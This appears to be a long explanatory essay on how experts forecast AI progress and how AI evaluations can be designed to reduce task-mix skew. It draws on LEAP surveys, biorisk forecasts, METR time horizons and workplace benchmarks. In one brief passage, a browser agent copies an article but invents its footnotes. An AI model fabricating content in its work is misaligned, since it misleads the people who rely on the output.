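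### How an expert elicitation works

Researchers begin by choosing a panel. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict uncertain events, runs an ongoing panel called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. LEAP also surveys the public and a group of superforecasters, people who have made unusually accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics.

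Researchers have to word each question so that people can later agree on the answer. This is hard for a question such as whether AI progress has been "rapid", so LEAP asks panelists to predict what the panel will say in 2030. The answers are easy to misreport. If panelists expect 23% of their colleagues to choose "rapid", the chance that "rapid" will be the most popular answer could be far lower than 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first LEAP report after readers pointed out that it had presented a question of this type incorrectly.

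For quantities, LEAP asks for several points on each person's range of expectations. The median expert thought that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, and saw a 25% chance that the figure would be below 9%. Researchers usually pool the answers by taking the median, and score them once the outcome is known. A common scoring rule charges a penalty for each point:

penalty = p × (outcome − forecast) if the outcome is higher, or (1 − p) × (forecast − outcome) if it is lower

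Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave to an outcome below the forecast. For the 9% forecast, p is 0.25, so the penalty would be 0.25 × 20 = 5 if the outcome were 29%, and 0.75 × 4 = 3 if it were 5%. Forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by reporting what they believe.

Pooling experts' judgments cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that the whole panel shares, for instance because its members do similar work.

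### When would a model match the virologists?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert put it at 0.3%.

Participants then reconsidered the risk under 13 scenarios in which AI had gained some new ability by early 2026. In one, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. Most participants did not expect a model to do this until after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

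Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that they should now have considered an epidemic five times as likely. But those who expected no model to pass the test until the 2030s may have assumed that any model able to pass it would also be far more capable in other ways. When o3 passed so early, they could reasonably have concluded that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had thought.

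Both the experts and the superforecasters, whom the Institute had chosen for their record in geopolitics, expected the capabilities in the study to arrive much later than some of them did. Experts who spend the day handling cell cultures see a great deal that a chatbot can't do, which may have contributed to their error. But laboratory experience can't be the main cause, because the superforecasters made the same error without it.

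A comparison within the panel would be a better test. Of the 46 experts, 35 had laboratory expertise and 11 had only biosecurity expertise. But with groups this small, the study would probably have detected a difference only if it was about as large as the typical spread between individuals.

### Predicting the laboratory trial

The Institute later asked a similar mix of people to predict the result of Active Site's laboratory trial, in which novices worked with or without AI. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the forecasts with the results. The figures are for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

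| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% | 1.3x |
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% | 2.0x |
| All forecasters (77) | 12% | 27% | 2.3x |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8x |

The remaining 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists were furthest from the result, mostly because they overestimated the novices. They expected more than four times as many people to succeed without AI as actually did, and in relative terms they expected AI to help less than the superforecasters did. People who have done a procedure hundreds of times may forget how hard it was at first. If so, the virologists' own tasks shaped their judgment of people rather than of AI.

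The evidence for even that much is weak. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, although their order stayed the same in more than three-quarters of the resampled datasets that Parry and colleagues generated to check it.

A general tendency to underrate AI does not easily explain both studies. Forecasters underestimated how well models would do on a written test but overestimated how much they would help people in a laboratory. The economists and machine-learning experts who predicted the results of METR's programming trial also expected AI to help people much more than it did. Forecasters may assume that models with higher test scores also give more practical help. Some experts may also have overcorrected, because the laboratory forecasts came after o3's result.

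After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together after they had seen both the result and one another's forecasts.

### Forecasts by field

LEAP offers a broader comparison, because computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers presumably use AI for different things. Murphy and colleagues found that the differences between these groups were small and rarely statistically significant, but individuals still disagreed widely. When asked whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%.

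If a person's field largely determined their forecast, most of this disagreement would be between fields. However, a field is only a rough guide to the tasks a person does. A computer scientist may prove theorems, maintain old software or train models, and an economist may spend all day writing code. LEAP's main comparisons are by field, and the Institute does not appear to have published a comparison by how panelists use AI themselves.

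The groups are also fairly small. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 63 computer scientists and 60 economists. A comparison of groups that size would usually miss a difference of less than half a standard deviation. LEAP's results are therefore evidence against a large effect of field, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey that opened on 20 April 2026 and asked the panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best published figure at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already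 above the public's forecast and close to the other two.

The experts' answer implies that time horizons would double about every seven months, almost exactly the long-run rate in METR's 2025 paper. If they had applied the same growth to a starting point of 3.1 hours, they would have predicted about seven hours. METR's November results suggest roughly 4.5 to 7 hours for the best public models. The comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks by then, but it suggests that the panel was wrong mainly about how capable the best models already were, and less about how fast they would improve.

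The same survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. No panelist has tried AI on more than a tiny part of that work, so they had to imagine how it would perform on the rest. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and if so, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

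### Cotra's 24-hour forecast

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year, which would have given just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 in case the recent, faster growth continued.

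In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. This brought the figure halfway to the forecast in one step, with ten months left. In March, Cotra wrote that the forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours by December.

Task-mix skew can't explain an error in Cotra's January forecast. Cotra based it on a published chart covering many models rather than on personal experience of using them, and it predicted performance on the same kind of task that the chart measured. The rate of growth remained uncertain. The forecast implied a doubling about every five months. At the 3.6-month rate that METR reported in November, five hours in January would become about 46 by the end of December, a little above the top of Cotra's range.

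The January forecast may not have been wrong, though. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, so the real leap could have been much smaller than it appeared. In November, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, close to the forecast Cotra had withdrawn and well below the one that replaced it. The November figure comes from new and harder tasks, so it doesn't settle the question either. Forecasters of benchmark results have to predict what evaluators will measure as well as what models will be able to do.

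### Patel's podcast and the Millennium Prize

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, bases his forecasts partly on his own experience with AI models. In June 2025, he wrote that he had probably spent more than 100 hours building AI tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips for social media and help write essays (Patel, 2025). He rated the models "5/10" at these tasks and said the experience had "extended my timelines".

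Patel's explanation was that models did not learn on the job. A human editor gradually picks up what an audience likes, but a model loses the corrections it was given when the session ends. Patel therefore gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person, and thought less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped in 2025.

Daniel Miessler, in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, called this a "Skill Issue", arguing that the limits applied only to people who weren't using the technology fully. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying under Patel's essay, came closer to the idea of task-mix skew. Greenblatt thought that a failure to learn might well hold models back in podcast production, but that other problems held them back in most useful work. In software engineering, for example, he thought they were poor at working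 independently or got confused.

Greenblatt nevertheless expected dramatic change around 2032, as Patel did. A contributor to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development, also replied. This contributor agreed with much of Patel's account of current models but expected automated research to bring on-the-job learning sooner, by the end of 2028. How much people agree about what models do badly today thus doesn't determine how similar their forecasts are.

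By November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Earlier that year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was mathematics, where AI had gone from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. Patel also cited METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

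In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) responds to a reader who used AI every day at work, saw nothing like what Patel described, and asked whether Patel had a "real job" that involved using it daily. Patel answered that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize Problems but still couldn't be the podcast's video editor. The podcast work had not changed Patel's mind about AI, and Patel now thought video editing was the wrong task to judge it by, because if AI can do AI research, it can help build later models that learn to edit video.

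Patel had switched from one narrow set of tasks to another as a guide to the future. Whether the second is a better guide depends on how closely AI research resembles mathematics. Patel argues that both offer many results a computer can check. In AI research, for example, a computer can measure how well a newly trained model predicts text it hasn't seen. Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel also discusses, replied that most of the difficulty lies in choosing a measure the model can't game. If Wu is right, mathematics could mislead forecasters about AI research much as prototypes mislead people about payroll systems, because the models are strongest where someone has already defined success.

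In the 2025 essay, Patel had also warned of the opposite mistake, suggesting that some people were too pessimistic because they had never tried the best models in the field they knew best. Patel's example was a new project, in which Claude Code turned a vague description into a working application in ten minutes.

### Why forecasts miss

Outdated experience, rather than task-mix skew, may explain some judgments. This explanation fits people who tried a free chatbot once, but not Patel, who was using current models in 2025. Panels can also start from old figures even if their members have recent experience. LEAP told its panelists that generative AI assisted with 2% of work hours, although a later version of the same research put the figure at about 4.1%. Starting from the lower figure would tend to lower all the panelists' forecasts, whatever work they did.

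Others may have extrapolated the wrong trend, as Cotra thought in March, but extrapolation is still hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores predictions that 169 experts and superforecasters made in 2022. Individual forecasters did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend, and even their pooled median did not clearly beat it. Someone who abandons a trend because of one surprising model may therefore make a less accurate forecast.

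Forecasters outside AI companies also can't see unreleased models. Mowshowitz reports that including Anthropic's internal models raised an estimate of the company's recent acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, so the hidden models account for some of the gap between that forecast and the higher estimate, but probably less than half. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Company leaders' access to unreleased models could explain this ranking, but so could their different uses of AI or the fact that they have products to sell.

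Ordinary caution is the hardest to pin down. The 2022 forecasts help because they covered other technologies as well as AI.

| | Superforecasters | Experts in the field | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability given to AI results on four tests | 9.7% | 24.6% | All four happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $4.50/kg | $3.50/kg | $7.50/kg |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 Mt | 0.60 Mt | 0.01 Mt |

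The experts and superforecasters both expected too little of AI and too much of climate technology, so they weren't cautious about new technology in general. In each row, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. The experts may have known more about AI, or they may have expected more from whatever field they worked in. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

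The four AI results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a single unexpected improvement in language models could have produced most of them. And forecasters don't always underestimate AI. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in a survey about 2025 were about right on benchmarks, although they underestimated revenue.

### Questions that would separate the explanations

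Most surveys ask only for a future date or score, which mixes up two beliefs. A forecast depends on how capable someone thinks AI is now and on how fast they expect it to improve:

future time horizon = current time horizon × 2^(months ahead / doubling time)

Two people can make the same forecast of a 16-hour horizon in a year while disagreeing about today's horizon. One may think it is four hours and doubles every six months, and the other that it is two hours and doubles every four months. If today's horizon is four hours, only the first person is right about the present.

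A survey should therefore ask for both numbers for several kinds of task, including some the respondent has never given to an AI. It should also record which models each person has used in the past month, what they used them for, and whether they have access to unreleased ones. The explanations would then predict different patterns in the answers.

| Explanation | Pattern in the answers |
|---|---|
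| Task-mix skew | People using the same models give different estimates of AI's current ability on unfamiliar tasks, depending on what they use it for |
| Out-of-date experience | People who last used older models give lower current estimates, whatever their work |
| Wrong trend | Current estimates are accurate, but the expected doubling time is wrong |
| Unreleased models | People with inside access give higher current estimates for the best models, and outsiders catch up when those models come out |
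| Ordinary caution | People who give low forecasts for AI also give low forecasts for unrelated technologies |

The patterns could overlap. For instance, programmers may both use newer models and try different tasks, so the survey would need enough people to compare programmers and non-programmers who use the same model. As in the experiment proposed earlier, detecting a small difference could take about 250 people per group, and LEAP's whole expert panel is only slightly larger than one such group.

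## Which evaluation designs reduce the skew

Surveys can help explain why people disagree about AI, but an employer or a regulator can't tell from them whose estimate to use. To get a better estimate, evaluators have to change which tasks they test, how they average the results, or who decides when to use AI.

### Drawing tasks from real work

The most direct remedy is to define the target tasks first and then sample from them, as Brunswik proposed. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues did this for a large part of the US economy in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). They started with O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of 18,786 tasks sorted by occupation. GPT-4 picked out 11,768 tasks on which it estimated a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then turned almost all of these into specific assignments of about 150 words. In one, a restaurant worker has to write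 three bills by hand after the till breaks down, with happy-hour discounts and separate tax rates for food and alcohol.

The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and 41 models, the newest from August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation graded the answers, without being told that AI had written them. Of 60,845 answers, 60% were good enough to use without edits, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

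These figures give a rough idea of how much a person's occupation could skew their judgment of AI. The share of usable answers ranged from 50% for legal tasks to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair. Someone who judged AI only by the legal tasks would underestimate its success rate across the whole sample by about 10 points, and someone who judged it only by the repair tasks would overestimate it by 9. The standard matters more than the occupation, since raising it from "usable" to "better than an average worker" lowers the success rate by 33 points.

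The choice of tasks also affects how AI seems to improve. In this study, the estimated success rate falls only from about 63% on one-hour tasks to 57% on ten-hour tasks. When Mertens and colleagues reanalysed METR's time-horizon data, they found a slope four times as steep, which would lower the rate from 63% to 37% over the same range. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed the slope. They think it may have more to do with the task environments, because METR's tasks were mostly software problems with definite answers. If they are right, someone who relied on METR's suite would expect models to go quite suddenly from failing at a given job to succeeding, while someone who relied on the O\*NET sample would expect steady gains on short and long jobs alike.

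However, the assignments leave out much of what makes real work hard. Each one had to contain all the necessary information, and the models could not open files, ask questions or write answers longer than 700 words. A payroll maintainer's undocumented exceptions could not appear in such an assignment unless someone had first written them down. These omissions probably make occupations look more alike than they are.

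Some selection also remains, because GPT-4 had already removed the tasks that seemed least suited to AI and participants chose which of their occupation's tasks to grade. Mertens and colleagues warned in an earlier version that the sample probably contained too many occupations that are easy to survey, and those occupations may also be easier to automate. The overall figures also count every rating equally, so a task that a million people do each day can count for no more than a rare one.

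The method is slow and expensive. Collecting the ratings took about ten months, and the researchers had to discard and replace 43% of the original data because of quality problems. The graders confirmed that the assignments were realistic, but the researchers did not check whether a model that scored well would succeed in the job itself.

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, proposes a cheaper approach that keeps more of the messiness of ordinary work. People would pick three tasks they do regularly, spend a short time getting AI to attempt them, record where it failed, and repeat the test as models improve. Epoch AI contrasts this with GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 realistic job tasks. It estimates that paying experts to do those tasks would cost about $700,000, before other expenses. Models soon matched the experts on GDPval, yet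 AI's effects on the economy remained small. Epoch AI attributes this to benchmarks needing tasks that evaluators can run and score quickly, which rules out much ordinary work.

The Epoch AI writer tried three tasks with the models available in early 2026:

- Claude Code rebuilt the website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions were wrong.
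- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article. After two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments in total, the writer still thought it would be better to start again.
- ChatGPT's browser agent copied an article from Google Docs to a newsletter site, but invented the footnotes.

The last task is mostly tedious copying, which takes the writer about two hours. A benchmark designer might never have thought to include it. The writer also applied a realistic standard, which was whether the result was good enough to use.

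Three tasks are too few to estimate a success rate. Even if they had been a random sample of the writer's work, three failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. The writer deliberately chose tasks that seemed fairly hard for AI, spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each, and acknowledged that more intensive users might get better results.

If evaluators logged their work for a month and drew tasks from the log at random, they would no longer choose which tasks to test. With three such tasks each, 100 people could estimate AI's average success rate across the group to within about 6 percentage points, although the rate for each person would remain very uncertain. Epoch AI suggests that lawyers, economists and mathematicians repeat the exercise, but volunteers might be unusually interested in AI.

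### Reweighting results to the target mix

Evaluators who already have results can sometimes correct them without running new tests. They report the success rate for each type of task, then average the rates, weighting each by that type's share of the target tasks. Pollsters weight responses in a similar way when too few young people answer a survey.

Suppose an insurer wants to know how often a model can write a customer letter that needs no correction. A team tests the model on 200 letters.

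| Type of letter | Letters tested | Share of tests | Share of the insurer's letters | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine claims | 120 | 60% | 30% | 90% |
| Policy questions | 60 | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Complaints | 20 | 10% | 40% | 40% |

The model succeeded on 158 of the 200 letters, or 79%. Weighted to the insurer's own letters, the rate is

0.3 × 90% + 0.3 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 64%

The correction takes almost no effort, but it makes the estimate less precise. Complaints now count for 40% of the result, and the team tested only 20 of them, so the margin of error grows from about 5 points to about 9. Testing more complaints would reduce the margin.

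The method can't give a single overall success rate if the team never tested one type of letter. Suppose a quarter of the complaints, or 10% of all letters, come from customers' lawyers, none of which the team tested. The other letters contribute 60 percentage points to the overall success rate. The lawyers' letters could contribute anything from 0 to 10 points, so the team can say only that the rate is between 60% and 70%. If half of the work were untested, the range would be 50 points wide, and no choice of weights could narrow it.

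Selection within a type is harder to notice. Suppose staff sent the team only the half of complaints they thought the model could handle. If the model would succeed on 10% of the rest, its true success rate on complaints is 25%, and its overall rate is 58%. The team would still report 64%, because nothing in its table shows that the tested complaints were unusually easy. Reweighting works only if the tested tasks of each type resemble the untested ones.

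METR's second trial had both problems. TFD tried to adjust for the withheld tasks but pointed out that no adjustment could truly correct for data nobody had collected. The estimate depends heavily on assumptions about the missing tasks. If half of the tasks were missing and AI would have saved 50% of the time on them, the average of that and the 6% saving in the data would be 28%. If AI would have saved 10% on them, the average would be 8%.

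Reweighting also does not correct for differences in standards and tools, and it requires the target mix of tasks to stay the same. If the insurer's staff start writing more letters because AI has made them easier to write, last year's shares will no longer describe the work. None of the AI studies discussed here has tested whether reweighted results predict performance on the target tasks better than the raw figures.

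### Repairing a trial that people avoid

If people withhold the most important tasks, evaluators have to change the trial itself. After problems with its second trial, METR listed six ways to continue its research, three of which are new kinds of experiment.

One design gives every developer the same fixed task. Developers then can't withhold the tasks that suit AI best, and researchers can compare times directly. But the evaluator chooses the task, so the result could still have a large task-mix skew. Developers would also know the task less well than their own code, so the trial may overstate how much AI helps maintainers. Drawing several tasks at random from a defined set of real projects would reduce the skew, but the code would still be unfamiliar.

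METR could also assign developers, instead of tasks, to work with or without AI, so that each person would use it for everything or for nothing. People who knew they could use AI would have no reason to withhold tasks. However, METR expects more developers to refuse to take part, because they would risk having to do all of their work without AI instead of half. Developers would also have to list their tasks before learning which group they were in. Otherwise, people with AI might submit 20-hour jobs that people without it would withhold, and AI could appear to slow developers down.

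Randomly assigning developers instead of tasks also gives a less precise estimate. When METR randomly assigns tasks, it can compare each developer's work with AI to the same person's work without it. When it assigns developers, a few unusually fast people in one group can distort the result. If a fifth of the variation in task times came from differences between developers, 800 tasks from 57 developers would provide only about as much information as 220 tasks from 220 different developers.

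The third option is to run shorter, more intensive sessions and possibly pay more. People who would refuse to work without AI for several months may agree to a week. At the first trial's rate of $150 an hour, a 40-hour week for 57 developers would cost $342,000, three times as much as at the second trial's rate. A week is also too short for many large projects or to show whether code written with AI is harder to maintain. If AI saves the most time on long jobs, this design would underestimate its benefit even if everyone took part.

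METR's other options don't require people to work without AI. Usage data, such as transcripts or the share of public code changes written by agents, can include people who would refuse to join a trial, but someone still has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Questionnaires can reach those people too, but the results depend on respondents' estimates and on the wording of the questions. Tests of agents working alone don't depend on volunteers, but they can't measure how much faster a person works with an agent's help.

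Any experiment that measures time must also account for quality. Some developers told METR that their finished work differed depending on whether they could use AI, for example in how much documentation or how many tests they wrote. A comparison of times will miss the benefit of AI if people use it to do a more thorough job in the same time, and will exaggerate the benefit if they hand in worse code sooner. Maintainers could grade the work without knowing who had used AI, which would make the trial more expensive but more informative.

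METR's later fixed-task pilot had no group without AI. So although there is good evidence that the old design stopped working, there is not yet good evidence that any of the replacements solves the problem.

### Matching a model's abilities to a task

Evaluators can't learn much from sampling, reweighting or trials about a kind of work that nobody has tested. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap by measuring the abilities behind a model's scores. In their analogy, a coach who knows that an athlete can jump two metres can predict the next jump better than one who knows only that the athlete cleared 85% of past attempts at unknown heights.

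The researchers first defined 18 mental abilities, including working memory, planning and understanding other people. Two language models then rated about 19,500 benchmark questions from 0 to 5 on how much of each ability they required. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the raters did not agree, and combined the other 16 into eight groups because hard questions tended to require several at once.

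They could then estimate a model's abilities from the questions it got right and wrong. For each ability, the calculation uses

margin = log(ability) − demand level

A positive margin means the model has more of the ability than the question requires. Each step up the demand scale makes a question about 2.7 times as demanding. The calculation can let strong abilities make up for weak ones, or let the weakest ability limit the result. For example, a good writing style may make up for a small gap in knowledge, but it won't help a model that can't follow the plot of a story it has to summarise.

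Prunty and colleagues surveyed 410 employees in six broad kinds of job about their work. Each person chose their five most important work activities, then divided 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most for each activity. They were describing their own work, which they know well, rather than guessing what an AI can do. Researchers can also test a new model without repeating the survey.

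The final score multiplies the abilities together, with more weight on the important ones:

suitability = ability₁^w₁ × ability₂^w₂ × …

A model's suitability for a task is the weighted geometric mean of its ability scores, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose a model scores 16 for knowledge and 4 for planning. If knowledge has a weight of 0.75 for answering customers' questions and planning has 0.25, the model's suitability is 11.3. For organising deliveries, with the weights reversed, it is 5.7. A company might therefore try the model on customer questions first.

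But importance is different from difficulty. Organising deliveries might require a planning score of only 3, which the model could manage, while answering customers might occasionally require an 8, and the model would fail. Prunty and colleagues say that their score only compares candidates and is not a probability of success, so companies should still run a pilot. A more basic objection, from Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that no good scale exists on which one more unit always means the same improvement in AI capability. If so, a suitability of 11.3 can't be called twice as good as 5.7, and even the order of two tasks might change under a different scale.

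Researchers tested the method on simulated AI systems whose abilities they already knew, and used it to profile six real ones. That is weaker evidence than showing that high-scoring models do better at work. The benchmark questions were also fairly undemanding. None reached level 5 on any of the combined abilities, and few reached level 4, so the profiles are of little use for judging the hardest jobs. Employees also tended to name the same core abilities for different activities. If the weights hardly vary, the score won't distinguish well between activities.

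### Saying what a score means

Evaluators who use ability profiles assume that the same underlying abilities explain success on both benchmark questions and workplace tasks. Most benchmarks depend on an unstated assumption of this kind. Jo and Wilson argue that evaluators should state their theory of capability, meaning what they think a score measures and how the measured capability produces right and wrong answers.

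The simplest theory defines capability as the average score on a particular mix of questions. A model that gets 80% right has a capability of 80% on that mix, but this doesn't predict its score on a different one. Another theory treats capability as a hidden ability that makes success more likely on every question, depending on the question's difficulty. Evaluators can then predict results on new questions, but only if the theory describes the model correctly. A third theory divides capability into separate skills and specifies which ones each question needs.

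Jo and Wilson applied four theories to seven open-source models on eight kinds of task. One model had the same accuracy on two of the tasks, but under the hidden-ability theory it scored lower on one because the questions were easier. The theories based on skills also produced different results from the same answers. Under one, wrong answers about films counted partly as poor social reasoning. Under another, which included general knowledge as a separate skill, they counted as poor general knowledge instead, and the models scored much higher on social reasoning.

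The researchers propose a short "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators would record what a higher score means, which skills the tasks require, which conditions they varied or held fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under another theory. The insurer's team might write that 64% is an average for the company's current letters, that they used one set of instructions, and that the figure does not predict success on letters from lawyers. Completing the card takes little effort, but checking several theories requires more data and statistical work.

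Some evaluators may object that benchmarks exist to help engineers improve models quickly, and that a simple average is enough for that. Jo and Wilson accept that use, but think people need the assumptions once they cite a score as evidence of general progress. Others care only whether a benchmark predicts results in real use. That seems the better test when real results are available, but before a model's release they often aren't. A stated theory then at least shows which prediction could turn out to be wrong. Jo and Wilson's experiment shows that the choice of theory matters, but not that filling in a card improves people's judgments.

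### Combining evidence

Evaluators can also compare results from methods with different weaknesses. A randomised trial shows what would have happened without AI, but only for people willing to join, whereas usage records also include people who would refuse. Benchmarks don't depend on anyone's memory, but they miss work that no program can score, which surveys can cover. A conclusion is more believable when several of these methods support it than when only one does.

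*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the automation of AI research. It proposes 14 measures, including benchmark scores, staff surveys, the number of researchers a company employs and the share of its research budget spent on computing power. It also suggests recording how researchers spend their time and how often AI-written work contains errors.

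Suppose staff at an AI company say in a survey that a new model has doubled their productivity, and its benchmark scores have also risen. If time records show researchers spending many more hours correcting the model's work, and serious errors are becoming more common, the true gain is probably smaller. The staff's claim is easier to believe if those hours and errors are both falling. Tracking them is useful because the results could have contradicted the survey.

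Each measure has weaknesses. Chan and colleagues point out that staff may stop mentioning a task once AI does all of it, because they no longer think of it as part of their job. A survey could then miss AI's greatest successes. Staff numbers could fall because of automation, but also because of a funding cut. They might even rise as AI improves, if people become more valuable for the parts of research that AI still can't do.

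Some of these measurements are much easier to collect than others. Companies already run benchmarks and could easily survey their staff every few months. Tracking researchers' time requires new software and raises privacy concerns, and tracing errors back to AI is harder still when people and models write the same document. Some results would reveal company strategy, so outsiders might see them only in confidence or as industry-wide totals. Reviewers with access to internal records can check more than the public can, as METR did at Anthropic.

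Combining sources works much less well when they share a blind spot. Suppose four sources each typically miss the truth by 20 points. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the four typically misses by 10. But if half of the variance in each source's error comes from a blind spot they all share, the average misses by about 16. Adding hundreds more sources of the same kind would reduce this only to about 14. In general,

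typical error of the average = σ × √(r + (1 − r) / n)

where σ is the typical error of one source, r is the share of the variance they have in common, and n is the number of sources.

AI research is a realistic example. Most of the relevant benchmarks test software engineering, and code counts measure only code. Time-tracking software can record screen activity, but not a researcher deciding during a walk which experiment is worth running. If AI made coding much faster but didn't improve the choice of experiments, all three sources could suggest that research as a whole had sped up. Their close agreement would make people more confident in the wrong answer.

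Evaluators should therefore list the kinds of work that each source misses before deciding how much to trust the sources' agreement. In this example, they could draw a random sample of projects from before and after the company adopted AI, and ask outside experts which ones had produced useful results. That would take longer than counting code and would still depend on the experts' judgment, but it would cover work that the other sources leave out.

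| Source of skew | Remedy | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People see only the tasks in their own jobs | Sample tasks from a defined population of work | Self-contained tasks leave out files, colleagues and unwritten knowledge |
| The tested mix differs from the target mix | Report results by task type and reweight them | Fails if a type is missing or the tested tasks were unusually easy or hard |
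| People withhold tasks from a trial | Give everyone the same tasks | The evaluator's choice of tasks can skew the result |
| People withhold tasks from a trial | Randomise by developer | More people may refuse to join, and the estimate is less precise |
| People refuse to work without AI | Run shorter, better-paid sessions | Costs more and leaves out long projects |
| Nobody has tested the model on this kind of work | Match the model's abilities to the task's demands | Gives a ranking, not a success rate, and has little evidence from real jobs |
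| People apply different standards | Have maintainers or experienced workers grade the results | Graders may disagree or reject good work |
| People use different tools and instructions | State the conditions and test several | Nobody can test every combination |
| People misjudge how much AI helped them | Compare work with and without AI in a randomised trial | Covers only the people and tasks that enter the trial |
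| Each method misses some kinds of work | Combine methods with different blind spots | Sources with the same blind spot can agree and be wrong |
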